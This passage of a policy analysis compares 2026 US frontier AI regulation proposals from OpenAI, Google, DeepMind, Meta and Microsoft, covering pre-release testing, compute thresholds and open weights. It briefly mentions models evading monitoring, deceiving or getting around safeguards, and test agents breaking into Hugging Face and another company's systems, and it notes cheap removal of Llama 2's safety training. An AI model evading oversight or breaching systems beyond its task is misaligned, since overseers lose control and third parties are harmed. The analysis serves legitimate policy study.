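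The developer would still face bad publicity, possible lawsuits and the loss of some customers. A published government warning would also make it very hard for the developer to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. These pressures might be enough if the danger were a flaw that exposed customers' data, which a company can fix and pay for. But Khan points out that liability after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

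CAISI could also be wrong. Suppose four out of five of its warnings were mistaken, and each warning delayed a model by two months. The government would delay four safe models for every dangerous one. That would not be worth it if the danger were a software bug that users could patch in a day, but it probably would be if the danger were a virus that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI's blueprint is about severe risks, so the developer would have the final say in the cases where a mistake could be hardest to reverse.

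In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz is less worried about the missing veto. He expects that if a test result were alarming enough, the security agencies would act with or without specific authority, and the developers would understand what was wanted of them.

Events soon supported him. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving each customer's access. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of approved customers that day, according to *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* (The US News).

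So OpenAI did not keep full control of the release, even though the government had no legal veto. The government influenced it through an improvised process, and in July Lehane was asking for a "consistent and repeatable" one. A statutory power to pause a release, with published criteria, a time limit and a right to appeal, could provide that. OpenAI's proposal has one advantage over Anthropic's, which is that the government would always commission its own test of the model. Anthropic would let officials go to court, but they would usually have to rely on evaluators that the companies had hired.

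### What would have to exist first

Khan examined what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. She found that many of its duties depend on definitions, tests and institutions that do not yet exist.

"Severe risk" is one of the undefined terms. It helps determine what companies must test for and which employee complaints the law would protect. An engineer who reported that a model had evaded its monitoring might lose that protection if a court decided that the risk was not severe.

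The blueprint does not precisely define a critical safety incident either. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents companies had to report still had no settled definition.

Other duties depend on measurements that nobody has agreed on. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and wants CAISI to create one with developers and academic researchers. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control either.

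She accepts that companies must contribute, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. To limit the companies' influence, she wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

She objects that the pre-release test may not bind anyone. CAISI could not stop a release, and the deadline would matter most when the agency was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks computing is a smaller problem than salaries and secure facilities, since running tests costs far less than training a model. A later Congress could also weaken compulsory testing without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's budget until it missed its deadlines.

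None of this shows that the basic design is wrong. New regulators often start work before their methods are complete, and OpenAI says it is offering principles for others to develop. But the order of the steps matters a lot because OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws.

### States first, then Congress

OpenAI calls its legislative strategy "reverse federalism". Under this strategy, a few states pass similar laws on frontier AI, and Congress turns their common requirements into a national law, which then preempts state rules on the same risks. The state laws it uses as models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In July Lehane credited California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification.

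He wanted a single national law for two reasons. He argued that different state rules would confuse consumers and use up money that companies, particularly small ones, could spend on safety, and that states lack the classified information and specialised staff to judge national security risks. He warned against "mission creep", in which states take on highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. States would keep their powers in areas such as child protection, electricity and education.

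The case for federal testing is strong, since it would be wasteful for each state to build its own laboratory, but it does not justify taking away states' other powers over frontier AI. Anthropic's June framework would have displaced only state rules on functions the federal government had taken over. OpenAI's proposal would displace state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks", which is potentially much broader. If Congress required an audit and a test but not embedded evaluators, a state might be unable to require embedded evaluators, even though no federal rule covered them.

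Khan also warns that state laws might disappear before the federal system works. OpenAI partly anticipates this, since preemption would come with the federal framework "in place". But the framework could count as in place as soon as the president signed the law, even if compulsory testing had to wait until CAISI was ready. Companies could then go years without either state rules or a working federal test. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had published its methods and started testing.

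Mowshowitz liked the blueprint more than he had expected and called it a serious starting point. He mainly feared that Congress would weaken state laws that were already compromises, preempt the states, and never return to the subject. He also worried that the federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and he thought million-dollar fines were far too small for companies of this size. He would consider a similar deal if the penalties were meaningful and the preemption was narrow.

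### From licensing to shared standards

OpenAI previously called for licensing as well as testing. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", as PBS (2023) reported. He also proposed independent audits and tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed", according to a transcript on the site Hygonews.

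Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested licensing or registration for developing as well as releasing models above a certain level of capability. In that respect he went further than Anthropic did in 2026.

By 8 May 2025 Altman's position had changed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises him as telling another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before releasing them. But a machine transcript by Coconote shows that he was asked about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the EU's, so he was rejecting government permission, not testing. He had proposed a form of government permission himself two years earlier. He also told the committee that he did not think the industry needed the federal standards agency to set AI standards, though they could be helpful, and asked for "sensible regulation that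 does not slow us down".

Altman's change of position had an obvious political explanation. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

The June 2026 blueprint brought back compulsory testing and federal standards, but not licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman, who was in Washington that week, asked lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing, and to reject any requirement for government approval before release. Stanciuc read the visit as an argument for keeping the existing tests voluntary, whereas the blueprint would eventually make testing compulsory.

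On 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules before Congress adjourned, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He promised that OpenAI would itself slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. One would designate organisations to assess AI risks, although in July he had warned states against technical reviews. He still preferred a federal system for such assessments, but said California could lead until there was one.

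Lehane attributed the change to Astra's abilities and to early evidence that AI was accelerating AI research. The company's agents could now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". Lehane also had a commercial reason: people and governments will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

Lehane also asked for a rule requiring developers to notify the victim promptly when a model broke through another organisation's security during development or testing and did material damage or gained material access. The blueprint had required reports only of incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in.

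The call for standards on slowing or stopping could eventually lead back to something like licensing. Lehane wants governments to help set these standards, but he does not say who would decide when a company must stop, or what would happen if it carried on. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency to make those decisions. The blueprint, which Lehane still recommends, leaves each release decision to the developer.

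The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argues that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller rivals. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. How well that protects newcomers depends on where Congress sets the threshold, which OpenAI has not specified. The article also lists an alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's proposed legal requirements, but Lehane was describing the company's own internal test.

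Political spending gives critics a better reason for suspicion. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, published by The Next Web, Stan (2026) contrasts OpenAI's praise for state laws with a political fund, backed by its president, Greg Brockman, that campaigns for federal law to override them. The fund, Leading the Future, had pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida, where the attorney general had just proposed letting the state suspend AI companies. Stan acknowledges that the money is Brockman's and that OpenAI does support bills in California, but concludes that OpenAI and Brockman are choosing which state rules they can accept.

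The politics of 2025 do not fully explain why OpenAI was asking for more regulation in September 2026, when the same administration was in office. On 15 September, Lehane backed parts of a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment. The blueprint had already asked for such a requirement in June, but now there was a bill that lawmakers could vote on.

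## Google's proposal for a regulator funded by the industry

Anthropic and OpenAI would both put a government agency at the centre of oversight. Google prefers a private organisation funded by AI companies and supervised by a federal agency. Its June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), calls this a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO.

The United States already has bodies of this kind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Google argues that such a body could keep up with AI better than a traditional bureaucracy.

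### How FARO would work

Industry funding would let FARO pay market salaries and hire people who understand the newest models. Some of its staff would hold security clearances. Its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, though Google does not say in what proportion. Google says the board should balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race".

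Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to this instruction. He argues that a regulator should be able to delay a system when the evidence is incomplete, and that if speed is a national priority, companies can portray caution as a threat to the country.

Google leaves open whether the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise FARO. The choice would affect how well the supervisor could check FARO's work. Commerce already has CAISI, and Energy runs national laboratories that study nuclear weapons, while Treasury knows more about regulating finance than about testing models. Google says the agencies that supervise such bodies have an "ultimate veto" over the private regulator, but it does not say that the agency could stop a model.

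A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. It would have to publish a safety framework that set risk thresholds and the safeguards for each. The framework would also have to explain how the company protected unreleased model weights, responded to critical incidents and handled internal governance.

Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied "appropriate standards" for testing and reducing risk. An outsider could check against the company's records whether it had followed its framework, but the claim about standards would mean little until FARO decided which standards were appropriate. The company would not have to attest that the model was safe, and it could use a new model internally indefinitely without attesting to anything.

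The white paper's standards for dangerous capabilities cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google does not list loss of control or automated AI research, both of which Anthropic and OpenAI include in their proposals. If FARO followed the list literally, it might test whether a model could break into a company's network on request, but not whether it would do so unasked.

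### Procedural audits and their limits

Google also suggests a yearly audit. Auditors have no agreed technical standards to apply, so at first they would only check whether a company had followed its own framework. Established audit firms could do this without judging whether a safeguard would stop a skilled attacker. Once FARO had adopted benchmarks and technical standards, it could require substantive audits of the models.

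*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, gives some support for this order. The three writers, two of whom have advised or led AI work at US government agencies, say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon get nearly full marks on benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the system. They would therefore begin by certifying companies' processes and continuous monitoring. They would also have public-interest organisations test the models, and state plainly that early results were provisional. FARO could do the same instead of waiting for perfect benchmarks.

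Google gives no date for moving to substantive audits. Members would help govern the body that decides when the standards are ready, and a member comfortable with procedural audits could always find fault with a proposed benchmark. Congress could prevent indefinite delay by letting the supervising agency write the standards if FARO had not done so within, say, two years.

Google also wants three protections for the companies under audit.

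1. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, such as model cards (short technical descriptions of a model). Google says this would make audits consistent and reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets.
2. The company could respond to the findings and present a plan to correct any problems before the auditor finished the report.
3. The final report would go to FARO in confidence, so that attackers could not learn about weak defences and rivals could not learn trade secrets.

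Of the three, the fixed set of documents would weaken an audit most. For example, a model card would not show whether a company had kept a promise to pause internal work. FARO could still protect trade secrets by letting auditors read logs and other sensitive records on the company's premises.

Letting a company fix a problem early is sensible, especially if it is a security flaw, but the final report should still record what went wrong. Otherwise a company might skip a biological test before a release, run it after the auditor noticed, and get a report that mentioned only the completed test.

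Confidentiality is reasonable for details of defences, but Google would apply it to the whole report, so customers, insurers and people harmed by a model would learn nothing from the audit. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is public and states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Gondwe suggests that FARO publish audit summaries, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. FARO would also need to decide whether board members from rival companies could read the full reports, an issue Google does not discuss.

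### What would be compulsory?

According to the white paper, bodies like FARO write and enforce binding rules. But in the blog post introducing the paper, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), wrote that the organisation would "verify independent, voluntary audits". The two descriptions may be compatible, judging by the verbs used in the paper.

| Duty | Google's wording | Likely status at first |
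|---|---|---|
| Joining FARO | Companies "would become" members | Compulsory |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | Each developer "should" do this | Compulsory |
| Attesting before a release | Developers "would attest" | Compulsory |
| Yearly procedural audit | Developers "could" hire auditors | Voluntary, according to Walker |
| Substantive audit | Developers "could be required" to undergo one | None until standards exist |

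On this reading, a company would have to make promises and state that it had kept them, but could decide whether to let anyone check. However, one passage has FARO ensuring that companies take part in annual audits, which suggests that audits would be compulsory. A law based on the white paper would have to specify whether they are. Compulsory audits would be much more useful because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

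Google does not clearly explain how even the compulsory duties would be enforced. It proposes no fine for a false attestation, and it does not say what would happen if a company refused to join or whether FARO could delay a release. It wants FARO to "verify" safety practices before launch, which could mean either inspecting them or filing the company's attestation.

Less than three weeks after Walker's post, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His proposed body is also based on FINRA, but it would test models itself, together with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United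 States.

His tests would also check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, which the white paper leaves out. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

This system is much stronger than the white paper's. It is also stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a model would have to pass tests before release, whereas Anthropic would make an agency show why a release should be stopped. The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis says compulsory testing "could quickly follow", but he doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

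Demis Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", although OpenAI rejects any power to block a release in its own blueprint. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials then drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

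### Brokers, power companies and AI developers

FINRA and NERC have power because the law requires companies to take part. A US brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel it, and expulsion can put it out of business. The American Medical Association, which Google also lists as a model, is a poor example because state boards license doctors, who can practise without joining the association.

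NERC's standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made such standards compulsory, and NERC can now fine companies that break them. If Congress set up FARO with voluntary audits, it might likewise make them compulsory only after an AI disaster.

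FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud. Its examiners inspected his brokerage, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. FARO could similarly miss problems that arise during development if its powers began only when a company released a model.

Industry funding creates another risk. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded regulator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA guards against this risk by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues still report a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

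The risk would be greater for FARO because it would have far fewer members. FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms, so it can survive losing the fees of almost any one of them. Only about five companies develop frontier models in the United States. If they shared the costs equally, each would provide about a fifth of FARO's budget, and a threat to stop paying would be hard to ignore. Gondwe wants funding that is required by law and administered independently, a board with a public-interest majority, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies.

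Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money out of writing the standards. Companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment and software. They would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This is a better arrangement than Google's, but someone else would have to fund the standards, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say who.

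The analogy is weakest on standards. A power company can measure its spare generating capacity, and a broker can calculate whether it holds enough capital. AI developers have not agreed on how much help with making a virus is too much. OpenAI, for example, had to choose its own biological warning threshold for GPT-6 Astra.

FARO could still begin compulsory security inspections straight away, because computer security is an established field. An inspector can check who has access to model weights, whether the company keeps proper logs and whether it has rehearsed its response to a theft. Google suggests borrowing from existing bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. FARO could add rules on dangerous capabilities as the tests improved.

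FARO would need good security of its own because it might learn secrets that a foreign army would want, such as exactly how a model could disable a power grid. FINRA inspections don't normally produce such secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want rules for classified findings in place before the first one arrives.

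### Is 10²⁶ FLOP the right threshold?

To decide which companies and models the regulator covers, Google would start with models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) to train, the threshold California uses in SB 53. Google calls this figure a placeholder because a threshold based only on computing covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. It wants FARO or the federal standards agency to promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction.

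The risk of missing dangerous models is now real. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan, who has access to the real figures as Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

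Counting more stages of training would not solve the problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 already counts later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that Kaplan's figure includes them too.

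Kaplan wrote "most", however, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company would have to join FARO if it had ever developed a frontier model, but the attestation would apply to each new frontier model. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic might therefore have to join FARO but could release most of its models without attesting to anything.

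A company that trained only efficient models might escape the rules altogether. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this when California's law was new, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar American models.

The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that new methods since then have made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and another small gain in efficiency would bring the compute needed below the threshold.

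If a capability now takes *C* FLOP to train and training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, the compute required will fall below a threshold of *T* FLOP after log(*C*/*T*) ÷ log(*g*) years. With a threefold gain each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁶ in about two years. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would add about two more years. The extra time is useful, but models that matter will eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

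Operations are also hard for outsiders to count. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its Opus 4 models, which is at least three times the true figure if those models were below the threshold. Part of the difficulty is that chips can do more operations in the same time when they use shorter, less precise numbers. By his figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but a simple count treats both kinds of operation as equal.

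Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on benchmarks that his proposed body would choose and regularly update. A capability test like this would reflect the danger more closely, but a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law requires a test. A company whose model scored just below the threshold would also have some reason not to search thoroughly for hidden abilities.

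The best solution is probably to choose companies by size and models by capability. A law could cover every developer above a certain level of AI revenue or research spending, much as Anthropic proposes, and require a short screening test of each major model. Models that did well on dangerous tasks would get full testing, however much computing was used to train them. The amount of computing planned would still be useful as an early warning, because a company knows it roughly before training begins, when there is no model to test.

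Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested basing limits partly on it. Loss would reflect some efficiency gains that counting operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

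California can eventually correct its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. Kaplan's disclosure is a strong reason for the department to recommend changing the threshold in its first report.

### The harms left to existing law

FARO would deal only with severe risks from frontier models. Google would leave most harms from everyday AI, such as fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy, to existing laws and the agencies that enforce them. It says that an act that is illegal without AI remains illegal when AI is used. It also argues that these harms need different solutions from national security risks, and that a new regulator might duplicate or contradict current rules.

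Google does support some new rules for everyday products. It wants federal law to make each chatbot remind children that it is not a person, ban rewards that encourage children to keep using chatbots, and require help for users who mention suicide. It would also require AI services to mark generated images, video and audio.

Gondwe objects that Google gets to define which harms are serious enough to warrant a new institution. Existing laws usually require a particular act, a victim and someone responsible, but AI can do harm through many small decisions. An employer might use it to rank applicants, assign shifts, monitor staff and recommend dismissals. A worker could gradually lose pay and opportunities without being able to show that any one decision was illegal.

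Gondwe's other example is a local newspaper. If chatbots summarise its articles, fewer people visit its website and its advertising income falls, even though no chatbot has copied a whole article. Google would let publishers opt out of having their work used for training. Gondwe replies that a large media company has the lawyers and engineers to opt out, while a freelance journalist may never discover that a developer has used their work.

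He is right that existing law may not be enough, but this is a stronger reason to improve employment, copyright and consumer law than to give FARO the job. Experts in biological weapons are not the best people to decide whether a hiring tool is fair. Google would also have far more influence over a body it helped to fund and govern than over an employment regulator.

Google's division has a practical weakness. Google describes everyday applications as running on less capable models, but developers also put their most capable models into products for the public. The same model could help a criminal find a software flaw and encourage a lonely teenager to rely on a chatbot. If FARO's tests revealed that a model encouraged this reliance, Google's confidentiality rule could keep the report from the officials responsible for child safety, so FARO would need a duty to pass such findings on.

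## Meta's case against review before release, and the views of Microsoft, xAI and Cohere

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each require developers to do something before or around a release, even if only to sign a statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to any fixed wait. He gave his reasons in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Zuckerberg does not mention the incident.

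He thinks the greatest danger is that only one company, government or AI system will have superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about hacking, so he sees limits on access as dangerous in themselves.

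He also argues against review on the grounds of competition with other countries. Rivals copy innovations within months, he says, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. He proposes that developers give the government training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it technical staff. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model came out, without delaying its release.

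Meta's argument holds only if officials can learn enough about a finished model from an unfinished one, a review would erase a meaningful part of the American lead, and wide access protects people better than restrictions do. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)* that Zuckerberg cites no sources, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### What a half-trained model can reveal

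Sharing checkpoints with the government has one clear advantage over the other companies' proposals, because officials would receive them while the developer was still keeping the model to itself. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is a leading company that trains powerful models and never releases them. Under his plan, officials would at least know that such models existed.

Testing an early copy of a model can also provide a warning. Twenty-seven days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. But its staff were already using Astra by then. A copy from the first stage of training would reveal much less, because a model practises long tasks, such as breaking into a network, only during the reinforcement learning that follows. An alarming result from an early copy is therefore a good reason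 to worry about the finished model, but a reassuring result is only weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

Officials would also have trouble testing safeguards halfway through training, because developers build many of their filters and monitors around the product they are about to sell, and these may not exist yet. The four firms that tried to bypass Astra's protections would have had little to attack at that stage.

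The plan to repair critical systems early has a similar limit. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 52 more challenges than its predecessor. Suppose officials had received a checkpoint only as good as the predecessor and repaired every weakness it found. If Astra could exploit those weaknesses and 52 others, the other 52 would still have been unrepaired when Astra was released.

Developers could solve most of these problems by also sending officials the final version, with its safeguards, and giving them time to study it, but that would be a review before release. Zuckerberg comes close to accepting such a review when he says the government may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems", because it can only have that advantage if everyone else gets the systems later.

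### What a month's delay would cost

The events of 2026 give only a rough idea of how long a review takes. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June, but that was because of an export order issued after the release. OpenAI spent the 27 days before Astra's release on both its own safeguards and outside tests, so nobody can tell how much time the outside tests added. Hassabis's proposal allows up to 30 days. A month is therefore a fair guess at the longest wait an orderly review would cause.

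A month would be a large part of the lead that the best closed models have over the best models with downloadable weights. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that this lead was about four months in June. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

However, these figures compare models that customers can already use. During a review, the developer could keep using the new model internally and training the next one. If every American model came out a month late, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, rather than by another month with each release, unless the lost sales slowed later research.

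China's progress might slow as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or distil (distilling a model means training another one on its answers). The paper is about slower development, but its point about distillation also applies to a delayed release, since a company can't distil a model it has no access to. Zuckerberg's own remark about rapid copying supports this argument. But Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, so a delay would still shorten the American lead, though probably by less than a full month.

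Zuckerberg accepts that taking longer may be safer when American companies are well ahead, but he opposes "a rigid process and review timeline" for every model. That is a reasonable objection to making a minor update wait 30 days. Congress could address this objection by basing the length of the review on how dangerous the first results looked, up to a fixed maximum.

### When wide access protects people

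Wide access to a model helps defend against cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used openly available models to fix its systems after agents in an OpenAI test broke into them. But a small hospital may take months to install a repair that an attacker can study in an afternoon, so a short head start for defenders is valuable.

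The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Having a superintelligent biologist does not protect you from a virus that someone else made with theirs. Zuckerberg admits that history offers little guidance on this risk. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". The first two measures are sensible but will take years, and waiting for harmful examples is a bad plan because the first one could be an epidemic.

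### Who would learn the results

Zuckerberg's plan would give the government the models, but he does not say which agency would test them, whether it would publish anything, or what it could do if it found a serious danger. A hospital that bought a model from Meta would have no right to know that officials had found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, proposes that developers publish the government's findings.

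Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Zuckerberg says that it is in nobody's interest for him to decide alone, and he encourages other companies to do something similar. This is a real but limited concession, because he controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace the directors, and he doesn't say that they could stop a model that failed.

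He leaves out most of what the other developers have offered. Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits and little about transparency reports, although Meta was the only one of the five companies they compared to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement. Nor does he propose a duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, or any rule about who pays for harm. (Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.)

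Meta's conduct gives outsiders a reason not to rely on its promises alone. Zuckerberg presents a data centre in Louisiana as a model of how to work with local communities. But Platformer, citing New York Times reporting, notes that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and that there was no public meeting before state officials announced it.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

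Zuckerberg also wants developers to keep publishing the weights of some models, and many other companies agree. On 24 July a group of companies released an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), to ask policymakers not to restrict such models too early. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Meta, Amazon, Cohere and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

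Anthropic did not sign the letter. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Dario Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and competition but not about safeguards. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits, and he considers worry about such limits reasonable after the Fable 5 episode.

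The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They argue that open weights let more people inspect a model to find and fix its flaws, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They also admit that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

This admission matters for testing. Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable 5 after the release, and it could cut off every user when the government intervened. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, because copies will remain on other people's computers. A test before publication is therefore the last one that can prevent harm, which makes the case for review strongest for the kind of release Meta champions.

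The test also has to be harder. A user who runs a model on their own computer can leave out any filters the developer built around it, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A tester therefore learns very little from how often a model refuses dangerous requests on release day, and needs to know what a determined group could do with the model after retraining it. OpenAI tried to find this out before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, by training the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking and then measuring the result. Retraining methods improve, so a developer should also leave a margin for error.

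Testers should compare the results with those of models that people can already download. Holding back an American model achieves little if a Chinese one gives an attacker the same help. But the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a developer can't withdraw released weights after someone demonstrates the harm.

One sensible compromise is to offer a model as a closed product first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights some months later. Meta has done something similar, though perhaps for other reasons. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, and in August promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

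Open weights solve one problem with testing because anyone can examine the model without the developer's permission. Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release, but no developer can keep testers from a model once its weights are public. By then, however, the testers can only warn people about what they find.

### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft and Nvidia led the July letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Three years earlier, Microsoft had asked for much stricter rules. Its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed a new regulator that would license powerful models before deployment and license the data centres that trained them. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, developers would also notify the government before large training runs, and licensing would include outside testing. Companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure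 would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that went wrong.

This was close to what Sam Altman told the Senate the same month. It was stricter than anything Anthropic proposed in 2026, because a developer would need permission before every covered release.

Microsoft's later statements have a different emphasis. In February 2025 it published its own safety framework, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. Its president, Brad Smith, has since criticised the current mix of American rules as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". That complaint about unclear rules could support either a licensing law or a lighter one. The letter of July 2026 warns against "premature restrictions" on open models. When Pielemeier and colleagues compared the companies that November, they still used the 2023 blueprint to represent Microsoft's position.

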